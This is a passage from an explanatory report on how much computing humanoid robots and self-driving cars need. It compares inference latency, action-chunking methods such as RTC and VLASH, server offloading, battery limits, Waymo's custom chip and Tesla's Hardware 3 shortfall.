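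In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), whose group from Nvidia and Stanford again includes Wenqi Jiang, analysed π0, GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero. They conclude that for smooth, responsive dexterity, humanoid robots need substantially more arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, advise chip designers to prioritise bandwidth and a fast CPU over peak arithmetic speed. The choice of models may explain much of the difference. For models like π0.5, the measurements support the need for more bandwidth much better than the need for more arithmetic speed, but a robot running DreamZero would need a great deal more of both.

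## Can the delay be hidden, or the computing moved off the robot?

A robot can keep moving during each inference by carrying out actions it already has while the computer works on the next ones, or it can send its images to a faster computer elsewhere. Engineers use both methods, and both keep a robot moving smoothly, but smooth motion doesn't guarantee a quick response to a surprise.

### Acting on an old image

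π0.5 produces actions in chunks of 50. At 50 actions per second, each chunk lasts one second, so the model can keep an arm in constant motion by running only once a second. But the robot carries out the last action in each chunk more than a second after the camera took the image used to choose it.

Robots often use only part of each chunk for this reason. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes the usual routine with π0.5. In the paper's set-up, the robot carries out 25 of the 50 actions, which takes half a second, then stops for about 90 ms while a nearby computer produces the next chunk. Stopping wastes time and changes how the arm moves, because the recorded movements the model learned from contain no such pauses.

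Using even fewer actions per chunk would let the robot respond sooner, but its movements would become jerkier, because there are usually several good ways to do a task and the model may pick a different one each time it runs.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, give a formula for the longest time a stop-and-wait robot can take to respond to a change. In the worst case, something happens just after the camera takes an image. The robot finishes the inference based on that image (L), carries out the resulting actions (D), and runs another inference on a new image (L again):

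longest wait = D + 2L

When π0.5 runs on an H100 with half-second chunks, L is 23 ms and the longest wait is 546 ms. On the slower RTX 4090, L is 32 ms and the longest wait is 565 ms, so the choice of chip makes little difference to the wait.

### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

In asynchronous inference, the computer works on the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. If the computer starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends, and the robot switches to each new chunk immediately, D drops out of the formula. The longest wait becomes 2L, so the chip's speed now matters a great deal. The wait is 46 ms on the H100. On Thor, it would be 88 ms with the most heavily tuned version of π0.5 and 810 ms with ordinary PyTorch.

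Joining the chunks is difficult because the model plans each one from where the robot was when inference began, and the robot has moved since then. The new chunk may also follow a different strategy. Black and colleagues illustrate this with an arm that has started to pass above an obstacle when a chunk arrives that passes below it. Jumping from one path to the other would jerk the arm violently, and averaging the two could steer it into the obstacle. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a jump on a real robot that simply switched chunks. One joint's commanded position changed by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees, almost at once.

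Real-time chunking (RTC), which Black and colleagues propose, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, inference takes as long as four actions, and the robot has carried out five actions since the last inference began. That leaves 11 actions from the old chunk. The robot will carry out the first four before the new chunk is ready, so the program freezes them. It can still change the next seven, but it steers them towards the old plan. The last five actions of the new chunk lie beyond the end of the old one, and the model chooses them freely.

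The steering happens during denoising. At each step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one, and pushes the new actions towards the old. A weight sets how strongly it pushes each action. The weight is 1 for frozen actions and 0 for free ones. In between, for action number i (counting from zero), it is:

weight = c × (e^c − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

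H is the number of actions in a chunk, s is the number carried out since the last inference began, and d is the delay measured in actions. In the example, the weight falls from 0.71 for the first action that can still change to 0.01 for the last. The robot therefore keeps to its plan for the next moment and can depart from it more and more after that.

Black and colleagues tested RTC in a simulator on 12 tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. RTC handled delay better than simply switching chunks, averaging them, or generating many chunks and picking the one that fitted best. They then ran π0.5 on a real two-armed robot for 480 attempts at six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. To imitate the delay of a larger model or a distant server, they added 100 or 200 ms in some attempts.

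RTC worked equally fast at every delay. The stop-and-wait robot slowed down steadily as the delay grew, and averaging the chunks made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. RTC's lead was statistically significant only with the added delay. RTC also finished tasks sooner when Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the stop-and-wait robot's time, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

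This is good evidence that software can hide about 300 ms of delay when the surroundings stay still. Shirts, cables and dishes mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them. With 200 ms of added delay, the robot's next 16 or so actions, or 320 ms of movement, were already fixed each time an inference began, and camera images captured during that time could not change them.

### Predicting where the robot will be

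RTC also adds delay, because the program has to calculate backwards through the network to work out how to adjust the actions. In tests by Black and colleagues, this raised the inference time from 76 to 97 ms. Tang and colleagues measured a larger increase on an H100, from 23 to 48 ms. Several later methods avoid the extra work by changing how the model is trained. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes one of these and reports better results than earlier methods, with no added inference time.

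VLASH, a method from Tang and colleagues, uses the robot's planned actions to work out where the arm will be when the next chunk arrives. If the robot will carry out two more actions before then, the program adds those movements to the arm's current position. It gives the model this future position together with the latest image. Ordinary models make too little use of the position for this to work, so Tang and colleagues retrain them on examples that pair one image with several later positions and the actions that follow each.

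In tests with π0.5 on a laptop with an RTX 5090 chip, the robot returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves with VLASH and none with stop-and-wait inference, simple switching or RTC. In a game of hitting targets as they lit up, it averaged 28.8 hits per round with VLASH, 11.0 with RTC and 3.2 with stop-and-wait.

VLASH predicts only the robot's own movement. The model's input still shows the ball where it was when the camera took the image, so the model has to learn from its training examples to aim ahead of that position. That seems feasible for a ball in flight, but it wouldn't help with a person who changes direction after the camera takes the image.

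Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at the robot company Magiclab, compared six asynchronous methods on one robot. They used π0.5 to control the robot and tested each method on 30 attempts at folding a crumpled T-shirt.

| Method | How it joins the chunks | Inferences per second | Shirts folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legato | The model learns in training to continue its own movements | 2 | 29 of 30 |
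| VLASH | The model receives the robot's predicted position | 2 | 28 of 30 |
| Temporal smoothing | The program blends the end of one chunk into the next | 3 | 23 of 30 |
| Training-time RTC | The model learns in training to continue from fixed actions | 1 | 19 of 30 |
| Simple switching | The program does nothing | 1 | 19 of 30 |
| RTC | The program freezes some actions and steers others | 3 | 18 of 30 |

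RTC did no better here than simple switching, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Black and colleagues. Wu and colleagues ran each method at the settings that had worked best in earlier trials, so the inference rates differ, and they did not test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. They also did not test the stop-and-wait robot that RTC had outperformed. The gap between RTC and VLASH is probably too large to be due to chance, but RTC may depend more than the others on careful set-up.

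One inference took about 62 ms, so the computer could have run π0.5 roughly 16 times a second, but the best settings ran it only one to three times a second. For folding a shirt, how the robot joined its action chunks mattered far more than how often the model ran.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A robot can also use a slow model to plan a few times a second while a small, fast one controls its movements.

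Helix, which the company Figure builds for its humanoid robots, is the best-known example. Curiosity's reference page *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* describes the first version, from February 2025. System 2, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, runs 7 to 9 times a second. It sends System 1 a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the task. System 1, a network with 80 million parameters, controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, both systems run on low-power chips inside the robot.

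A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Assume two bytes per parameter and one reading of the weights per inference:

System 2: 14 GB × 8 per second = 112 GB per second

System 1: 0.16 GB × 200 per second = 32 GB per second

The total is about half of Thor's memory bandwidth. Running System 2 itself at 200 Hz would take 2,800 GB per second, ten times what Thor has.

Helix 02, from 2026, also controls the legs. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes the addition of System 0, a network with only 10 million parameters that corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second and replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help, but Figure didn't publish error rates or the number of attempts.

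The latest version, Helix 2.5, came out in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure tested it in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour raised the success rate from 9 to 56 percent. The network design was the same with and without pretraining, so the gain came from training, not from faster inference.

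The gain from running a model at two speeds depends on how small the fast part is. Jiang and colleagues calculated that running π0's language model only five times a second, and its image encoder and action expert as often as possible, would raise the rate of new actions on Thor from 19 to just 28 Hz. The action expert is too slow to be a good System 1 because it takes ten denoising steps.

A smaller fast model also tends to be less capable. *CT-VAM* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 68 million parameters that runs on a small Jetson computer. It succeeded in 82 percent of attempts at simulated LIBERO tasks, against 86 percent for π0, which is almost 50 times larger. But it receives a code number for each task instead of an instruction in words. Li and colleagues suggest that a large model on a distant server could supply the task, but they neither built nor tested that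 part.

### When an object slips or a person steps in

The table compares these designs with the human response times that Zhang and Deng collected. The robot figures are worst cases. Those for Thor and Helix are calculated the same way as the rest, assuming that each inference starts when the previous one ends.

| Response | Delay |
|---|---|
| A person's limb resists a sudden stretch | about 30 ms |
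| A person's fingers tighten on a slipping object | about 75 ms |
| A person corrects a reach by sight | 100–150 ms |
| π0.5 on an H100, stopping between half-second chunks | 546 ms |
| π0.5 on an H100 with RTC | 97 ms |
| π0.5 on an H100 with VLASH | 46 ms |
| Tuned π0.5 on Thor, asynchronous | 88 ms |
| Helix System 1 at 200 Hz | 10 ms |
| Helix System 2 at 7–9 Hz | 220–290 ms |

The comparison favors the robots because the human times include the eyes, nerves and muscles, while the robot times cover only the computer. Wu and colleagues also measured the camera and arm delays on their robot. An image reached the computer about 50 ms after the camera took it, and the arm took another 15 ms to follow a command. With 62 ms for the model, the path from image to movement took 127 ms. They also trained a version of the model that needs two denoising steps instead of ten, which cut inference by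 almost two thirds, to 22 ms. This would shorten the whole path by less than a third, to 88 ms. The faster version was also somewhat less reliable, folding 26 shirts instead of 29 with Legato and 21 instead of 23 with temporal smoothing.

If a glass starts to slip, π0.5 can respond only once the slip shows up in an image, because it has no touch sensing. That may be too late however fast the model runs. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that detect forces as light as three grams, according to The Decoder, and System 1 connects all the sensors to all the joints. Helix 02 could respond faster than a person, provided it has learned to recognize a slip from touch data and correct it.

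If a person reaches into the robot's path, how quickly the robot can respond depends on which network has to detect them. System 1 also receives new images, but it is about 90 times smaller than System 2 and may not have learned to treat a hand differently from any other object. If the robot needs System 2 to interpret the scene, an arm moving at one metre per second could travel 22 to 29 cm first. An industrial robot usually has a separate safety system that stops it sooner, without interpreting what the person is doing.

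### Sending the images to a server

A robot can also send its images to a faster computer and receive actions back. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long this would take for π0 on a B100. The table gives the rate when the robot waits for each answer and when transmissions and inferences overlap.

| Connection | Latency | Rate when waiting | Rate when overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 3.3 ms | 301 Hz | 314 Hz |
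| WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms | 120 Hz | 314 Hz |
| Wired link to a nearby data centre | 23.4 ms | 43 Hz | 314 Hz |
| 5G | 27.8 ms | 36 Hz | 215 Hz |
| 4G | 73 ms | 14 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 4G to a distant data centre | 273 ms | 3.7 Hz | 50 Hz |

On the same assumptions, Thor, the robot's own computer, takes 53 ms with no network. The server is therefore faster than Thor over WiFi 7 or 5G but slower over 4G.

Over 4G, inference takes 3 ms of the 73 ms delay. The signal's travel time accounts for 50 ms, 25 in each direction, and uploading the compressed images takes about 20 ms. Overlapping these steps can raise the rate to 50 Hz because the robot can send a new set of images every 20 ms. A distant data centre adds another 200 ms of travel time without lowering that rate.

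Real networks are slower than Jiang and colleagues assume. Their calculation allows less than 1 ms for 1-gigabit Ethernet, but when Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on a separate computer over a local network, the network added 10 to 20 ms. Even with 15 ms of network delay, a B100 would still be comfortably faster than Thor, so the conclusion still holds for a robot in a well-connected building. Jiang and colleagues' assumption that the delay is constant matters more.

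### Why splitting one model usually loses

Many robots already carry a capable chip, but Jiang and colleagues find that splitting π0 between the robot and a server is always slower than running it all on the server, and usually slower than running it all on the robot. In this split, the server runs the large language model and the robot runs the small action expert.

Splitting the model between a server and the robot can be slower than running all of it on either one, because the action expert on the robot needs the language model's KV cache from the server. The cache is about 15 MB for each inference, some 10,000 times larger than a finished chunk of 50 actions (about 1.4 kB). Downloading it takes 12 ms over 10-gigabit Ethernet, 44 ms over WiFi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. The action expert then takes another 26 ms on Thor. Over WiFi 7 the total is about 75 ms, compared with 8.4 ms on the server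 alone and 53 ms on Thor alone.

A two-speed design can be split between the robot and a remote computer at a much better point. Helix's System 2 passes System 1 a single list of numbers. If the list had 4,000 entries at two bytes each, it would be 8 kB and cross a 5G connection in little more than the connection's latency. System 1 can also keep working with the last list it received if the next one is late. Figure runs both systems on the robot, although the design doesn't require it.

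### Seven robots on one chip

In *Where Does a Robot Think*, Chiam, Fong, Shan and four co-authors (2026) argue that planning will move to data centres for many robots while fast control stays on board. They wrote the article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the chip industry. They note that companies currently disagree about where to do the computing. Figure does it on the robot, Physical Intelligence runs its 5-billion-parameter model π0.7 on a separate H100, and DreamZero, Nvidia's video-predicting model, needs two GB200 chips to keep up with a single robot.

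Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on one B300, a newer data-centre chip, to find out how many robots could share the chip. Each inference gives a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so a robot stalls if the answer takes longer than that. They assumed a round-trip network delay of 10 ms, which means a chip in or near the same building. The chip could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99 percent of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, and no robot ran out of actions.

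They reached this speed partly by using a single denoising step, without the retraining that Nvidia uses to make one step work. They didn't check whether the resulting movements were good. The test therefore measures how many requests a chip can process. A robot that needed more steps to move well would take up more of the chip.

The 1.6-second limit is also very loose. It keeps the robot from stalling but has little to do with how soon the robot responds. If a robot sends an image when it starts one chunk and begins the next chunk when that one ends, the next chunk starts 1.6 seconds after the image and finishes 3.2 seconds after it. If seven robots share a chip and each needs an answer every 1.6 seconds, the chip has about 230 ms for each answer, so most of a 1.16-second wait would be time spent queuing behind the other robots. A robot with its own chip could respond several times faster,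 but the hardware would cost seven times as much per robot.

Sharing a chip works differently for a model like π0. Chiam and colleagues say that a chip could combine requests from many such robots, and that the number served would grow almost in proportion to the number combined. Judging by figures from Jiang and colleagues, the gain would probably be smaller. On a B100, the image encoder and the language model take 2.3 of the 3.2 ms per inference. Arithmetic limits their speed, and combining requests doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Combining could therefore save at most the other 0.9 ms, which would let the chip handle about 1.4 times as many requests. Even without combining requests, 314 inferences a second would be enough for 31 robots at 10 Hz each, if real software came close to that rate.

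### Batteries and dropouts

The strongest reason to move the computing off the robot is power. Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid's battery at about 2 kWh and its consumption in normal movement at a few hundred watts. One data-centre chip of Nvidia's current Blackwell generation draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW and needs liquid cooling. Chiam and colleagues write that such a chip would drain the battery in minutes, but by their own figures it would take about an hour and a half at 1.3 kW. The two chips that DreamZero needs would drain it in about 45 minutes, not counting the power used for movement.

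That is still a good argument against putting a data-centre chip in a humanoid, but a weaker one against Thor. If the rest of the robot used 300 watts, a 2 kWh battery would last about 75 minutes with one data-centre chip on board, 4.7 hours with Thor at its full 130 watts, and a little over six hours with the 20 to 30 watt board for cameras and wireless that Chiam and colleagues propose. Offloading adds about an hour and a half for a robot that can manage with a model small enough for Thor. A robot that needs DreamZero has little choice but to offload, because Thor has only about a fourteenth of a B300's computing power and would take around three seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement.

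Offloading moves the electricity use elsewhere without necessarily reducing it. A 1.3 kW chip shared by seven robots uses nearly 190 watts per robot, more than a Thor uses.

The main objection is that wireless connections are unreliable. A robot walking through a building has to switch between WiFi access points, and Chiam and colleagues warn that a switch typically takes longer than the robot can wait. Walls, machines and the robot's own body can block the signal. Robots also mostly send data, while phone chips and networks are better suited to receiving it. Chiam and colleagues consider jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next, the worst of these problems.

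Jitter slows a robot's responses because the robot has to allow for the slowest answer it is likely to get. RTC, for example, uses the longest of the last few inference times as its estimate for the next one. If inference normally takes as long as six actions but recently took as long as 16, RTC freezes 16 actions, and the robot is slower to respond even when the next answer arrives promptly.

Chunks give some protection against dropouts. A robot that has already received 50 actions can keep moving for a second without a connection, but it can't adjust those actions to new sensor data. Chiam and colleagues therefore want the robot to check constantly that the server is still responding, reject actions that are too old, and switch to a simple local program when the connection fails.

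How simple that program can be depends on the robot. An arm bolted to a table can usually hold its position until the connection returns. A humanoid standing on one leg with a pan of hot oil can't, so its balance control has to stay on board, as in Helix 02. A balance network with 10 million parameters running at 1,000 Hz reads about 20 GB per second, only 7 percent of Thor's memory bandwidth. Recognising that a child has walked into the kitchen, and putting the pan down safely, is harder for a local program. The more of that work the robot has to do without the server, the closer its own computer has to come to Thor's capability.

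## What have self-driving cars shown about how much computing is enough?

Self-driving taxis are the largest working test of real-time, sensor-rich AI. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 4,000 of them in 11 US cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*. Tesla has sold millions of cars with the promise that their hardware was good enough for full autonomy, but in 2026 it admitted that the hardware in about four million of them is not.

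It is easier to fit a powerful computer in a car than in a humanoid robot. A one-kilowatt computer that would drain a humanoid's battery in two hours could run for three days on a car's 75 kWh battery. A car also has a trunk to hold the computer and a liquid cooling system. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer that makes all its real-time decisions on board, so the car can still brake if it loses its connection. The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either half can take over if the other fails.

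### What Waymo's cars carry

According to Waymo (2024), its current system has 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), six radars and several microphones, and can see up to 500 metres. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the previous version had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo needs fewer cameras because each one captures more detail. Its new image sensor has 17 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026), about eight times as many as a 1080p camera.

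If all 13 cameras had that resolution and recorded 30 frames a second, they would produce about 20 GB of uncompressed data per second. One frame from each camera, cut into patches of the size π0 uses, would yield about 1.1 million tokens in total. π0's language model would need about 45,000 TFLOP/s to process that many tokens ten times a second, which is more than 170 times Thor's 16-bit peak.

Waymo avoids this by selecting which parts of an image its models process. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from a chip conference, describes how Waymo's custom chip cleans up the images and then cuts out regions of interest at whatever scale a model needs. The table compares the chip with Thor, using the figures Xu and colleagues list for Thor.

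| | Waymo's custom chip | Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 160 | 517 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 80 | 258 |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Maximum power | under 75 W | 130 W |

Waymo's chip has less than a third of Thor's arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth. Its balance point at 16 bits is about 290 operations per byte, compared with 945 for Thor, so it needs far fewer tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. It also has 64 MB of memory beside those units, and Waymo's software divides each model into pieces that fit there. This design is close to Xu and colleagues' advice to put bandwidth ahead of peak arithmetic. The notes list a lower bandwidth of 160 GB/s elsewhere, and ServeTheHome warns that they probably contain mistakes. Even at 160 GB/s, the balance point would be well below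 Thor's.

The custom chips handle only part of the work. Waymo pairs them with GPUs and ordinary processors, including some from AMD, as Infobae's *Qué chips usan los carros Waymo que no tienen conductor* (2026) reports. Waymo's own account gives no power figure for the whole computer.

### Why 1,000 TOPS can mean different things

Car companies usually quote arithmetic speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Waymo claims a combined speed of more than 1,000 TOPS for its custom chips. SiliconANGLE reports two of these chips, which would total only 320 TOPS at 8 bits according to the conference figures. Neither Waymo nor SiliconANGLE explains the difference. Waymo may be counting operations on numbers with fewer bits, or including the circuits that process the images before they reach a neural network.

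A TOPS figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the numbers used. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up much more of a chip than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers, so a chip can hold more of the 8-bit circuits. On both chips in the table, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. A computer with 1,000 TOPS would therefore match one Thor if the operations used 4-bit numbers, two Thors if they used 8-bit numbers and nearly four if they used 16-bit numbers. Some chip makers also include multiplications by zero that the chip skips in their TOPS figures.

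We can't simply convert one figure into another, because lower-precision numbers can change a model's output, as they did for π0.5 at 4 bits. Waymo told the conference that it favours higher precision to preserve detail.

Waymo says the computers in its cars can perform at least 1e15 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks this is probably enough for everything the human brain does, while Waymo's cars use it only for driving. Driving may need less, since Waymo had good reasons to leave a margin and nobody has found the minimum.

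### Tesla's promise

On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that all the cars it was making had new hardware that would let them drive themselves (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). Tesla's website claimed the next day that the cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and would be substantially safer than a human driver (*2016/10/20 text capture of Autopilot*, 2016). They had eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. According to The Drive, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy". Level 5 means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive it.

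The software for this didn't exist yet. While Tesla worked on it, it kept changing the computer.

| Computer | Production | Reported specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 (also called AI3) | early 2019 to early 2023 | 144 TOPS, 48 GB/s, 1.2-megapixel cameras |
| Hardware 4 (AI4) | since January 2023 | 384 GB/s, 5-megapixel cameras |
| AI4 Plus | planned for 2027 | 64 GB of memory, twice as much as AI4 |
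| AI5 | volume production planned for the second quarter of 2027 | about ten times AI4's computing power |

The arithmetic speed of Hardware 3 comes from techAU's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite for HW3 owners is rolling out now* (2026), and the bandwidths and camera resolutions come from 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). ClubAlfa's *The HW3 ghost* (2026) describes AI4 Plus. Tesla claimed the AI5 figure at its December 2026 shareholder meeting, as reported in 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026).

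On an earnings call on 22 April 2026, Musk said that "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" (Quartz, 2026). FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driving software, and "unsupervised" means that nobody has to watch the road. Musk named memory bandwidth as one of the key factors and said that about four million cars would need new computers and cameras. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) notes that many of the owners had paid thousands of dollars for the feature.

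Tesla has been vague about what it will do for Hardware 3 owners. In 2024 Musk proposed a free upgrade to Hardware 4, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla HW3 vehicles can’t achieve Unsupervised FSD* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) reported that he talked about upgrades and discounted trade-ins on the April 2026 call but wouldn't commit to a plan in July. In October Tesla skipped a shareholder question about the upgrade that was among the five most popular, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). On 3 December Musk agreed that owners could transfer the software to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amount or starting date.

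The replacement seems technically possible. Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* describes an owner who fitted a 2022 Model 3 with a Hardware 4 computer and new cameras in August 2026. The car could drive, although some error codes remained. Doing the same for four million cars would be a much bigger job.

### Why was the forecast wrong?

Tesla had a financial interest in its claim because it was selling the feature. But even an engineer with nothing to sell would have struggled in 2016 to estimate how much computing a self-driving car needed, because that depends on the program, and nobody had yet written one that worked.

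The bottleneck also turned out to be memory bandwidth, which Tesla's buyers rarely heard about. If a network runs 20 times a second and reads each weight from memory once per run, its weights can take up at most a twentieth of the data the computer can read in a second. At one byte each, 48 GB/s would allow at most 2.4 billion weights and 384 GB/s about 19 billion, no matter how many TOPS the computer had.

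Hardware 3 had less effective bandwidth than Tesla intended. At the December meeting, Musk said that it had an eighth of Hardware 4's because of a bug in a part of the chip that Tesla had bought from another company. "It was only supposed to be a 3x difference," he said, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). On the same assumptions, a threefold difference would have allowed 6.4 billion parameters, but we don't know if that would have been enough.

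It is also unclear how much of the problem is computing. Hardware 3's cameras have about a quarter as many pixels as Hardware 4's, and a faster chip could not recover detail they never recorded. Tesla's engineers also developed their newer software for Hardware 4, so it grew to fit a larger computer. A team limited to Hardware 3 might have found a smaller program.

In June 2026 Tesla released V14 Lite, a version of its newer software compressed to run on Hardware 3. Tesla trained it to copy the driving of Hardware 4 cars, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*. It can merge, park and respond to pedestrians, but the driver still has to watch. Hardware 3 can therefore do most of what driving involves, but whether its computing power is enough depends on how rarely it makes a serious mistake. A forecast of the computing needed for a task is of little use unless it also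 gives the acceptable failure rate.

The same uncertainty now applies to Hardware 4. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, still needs a driver's supervision, and Tesla's head of AI expects an unsupervised version in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Musk backs FSD transfer discount for Tesla HW3 owners* (2026). Tesla's taxis had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by 3 December, up from 2 million at the end of September, according to a Tesla investor's count in Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026). That is decent evidence that Tesla's newer hardware is enough for some cities, but it doesn't yet show that a customer's car could manage everywhere else.

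Waymo also moved to more powerful computers, and reports a twentyfold increase in raw computing power in eight years. But Waymo runs its own taxis, so it could wait to see what its software required before choosing the next computer, whereas Tesla had already sold its cars.

### How fast do driving models run?

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that its VLA had a delay of 99 ms in road tests. A car at 108 km/h travels about three metres in that time. The model takes in images from several cameras at several moments, so unlike most robot VLAs it can see how things are moving. It first writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, and then an action expert uses denoising to produce the path. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and each point needs only two numbers: the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.

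The reasoning takes time, but it seems to help. Nvidia found that the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicted the path. In simulation it also left the road 35 percent less often.

Other measurements of the model's delay are much higher. *FlashDrive* (2026) lists 704 ms for Alpamayo 1, the released version, when it generates one path. A car at 108 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. The set-ups probably differ in hardware and software, as they did in the widely varying timings of π0. The optimisations in *FlashDrive* cut the delay to 155 ms, during which the car would travel less than five metres.

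A car can reason in words while driving if the reasoning is very short. Writing the reasoning took 263 of the original 704 ms, which is only about 15 tokens at the measured 56.5 tokens per second. The optimised version writes 299 tokens per second, so the same explanation takes 50 ms, but one of 130 tokens would still take more than 400 ms.

When each version generated a single path, the faster one was more accurate, with an average error of 1.66 metres compared with 1.87 for the slower one. It was less accurate when each generated six paths and only the best one counted, with an error of 0.91 metres compared with 0.80. These errors are distances from the paths driven in recordings, so they don't measure how often either version would crash.

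Waymo divides the work by urgency, much as Figure does in its humanoids. According to ServeTheHome, a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data handles urgent tasks, and a vision-language model handles those that can wait longer. The chip also starts processing an image before the camera has finished reading it out, staying only a few hundred lines behind. Waymo describes the result as decisions "within milliseconds", which is too vague to compare with 99 ms.

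### A billion computers on wheels

The computers in a few thousand self-driving taxis use too little electricity to matter much, but most of the world's cars may one day drive themselves. Researchers at MIT studied that possibility and described self-driving cars as "datacenters on wheels". *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design* (2024) cites their prediction that a global fleet may need more computing than traditional data centres.

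A rough calculation, with round numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how the energy adds up:

1 billion cars × 1 kW × 1 hour of driving a day × 365 days = 365 billion kWh a year

The total is proportional to each of the first three numbers. If the computer drew 150 watts, the most that two of Waymo's custom chips would use, the total would be 55 billion kWh. Replacing private cars with taxis wouldn't reduce the total much, because fewer cars would each drive for more hours.

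The effect of the computer's energy use is easier to judge for a single car. An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km and averages 40 km/h needs 6 kWh for an hour of driving. A one-kilowatt computer would add a sixth to that and cut the car's range by about 14 percent, which is a nuisance for the owner but not a serious obstacle.

### What driving leaves out

Waymo's taxis are strong evidence that an onboard computer can process a great deal of sensor data quickly enough to drive in traffic, but much weaker evidence about robots with hands. Alpamayo-R1 outputs two numbers for each step of its plan, while π0 outputs 14 for a two-armed robot. A car also avoids contact with nearly everything except the road, but a robot's hand has to touch things, and the forces involved can change faster than a camera can record.

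Maps also make driving easier. According to Automotive Dive, Waymo matches detailed maps with live sensor data to work out exactly where the car is. The maps also allow some of the perception to be done before the trip, on computers that don't have to work in real time. A household robot can map walls in advance too, but not the locations of things people move around during the day, such as scissors.

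A self-driving car's onboard computer doesn't have to solve every problem a human driver would, because someone can help when the car gets stuck. Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, relies on remote operators for this, Musk said at the December meeting, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026). MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla is holding back sales to the public partly because private owners would need software to free a stuck car themselves. Remote help works because a stopped car can usually wait a minute for an operator. It wouldn't help a robot that drops a glass at table height, because the glass hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

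## Could other chips and sensors do the work with less power?

Unlike a car, a humanoid robot can't spare a kilowatt for its computer. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Several kinds of chip and sensor might bring robots closer to that figure, but most published results for them come from networks far smaller than a general robot model.

### How efficient is the brain?

Carlsmith's default estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, which at 20 watts comes to 5e13 FLOP/s per watt. Thor's 16-bit peak of 258 TFLOP/s at 130 watts comes to about 2e12 FLOP/s per watt. On these figures the brain is about 25 times as efficient as Thor, but at the low end of Carlsmith's range Thor is more efficient than the brain.

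| Estimate for the brain | Brain's FLOP/s per watt | Compared with Thor | Power needed at Thor's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 5e11 | Thor is 4 times as efficient | 5 W |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 5e13 | the brain is 25 times as efficient | 500 W |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 5e15 | the brain is 2,500 times as efficient | 50 kW |

Thor's efficiency is uncertain too. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) found no published 16-bit throughput figure for Thor that excludes skipped multiplications by zero. If Thor reaches the 400 TFLOP/s that Jiang and colleagues assume, the gap would shrink from 25 to 16.

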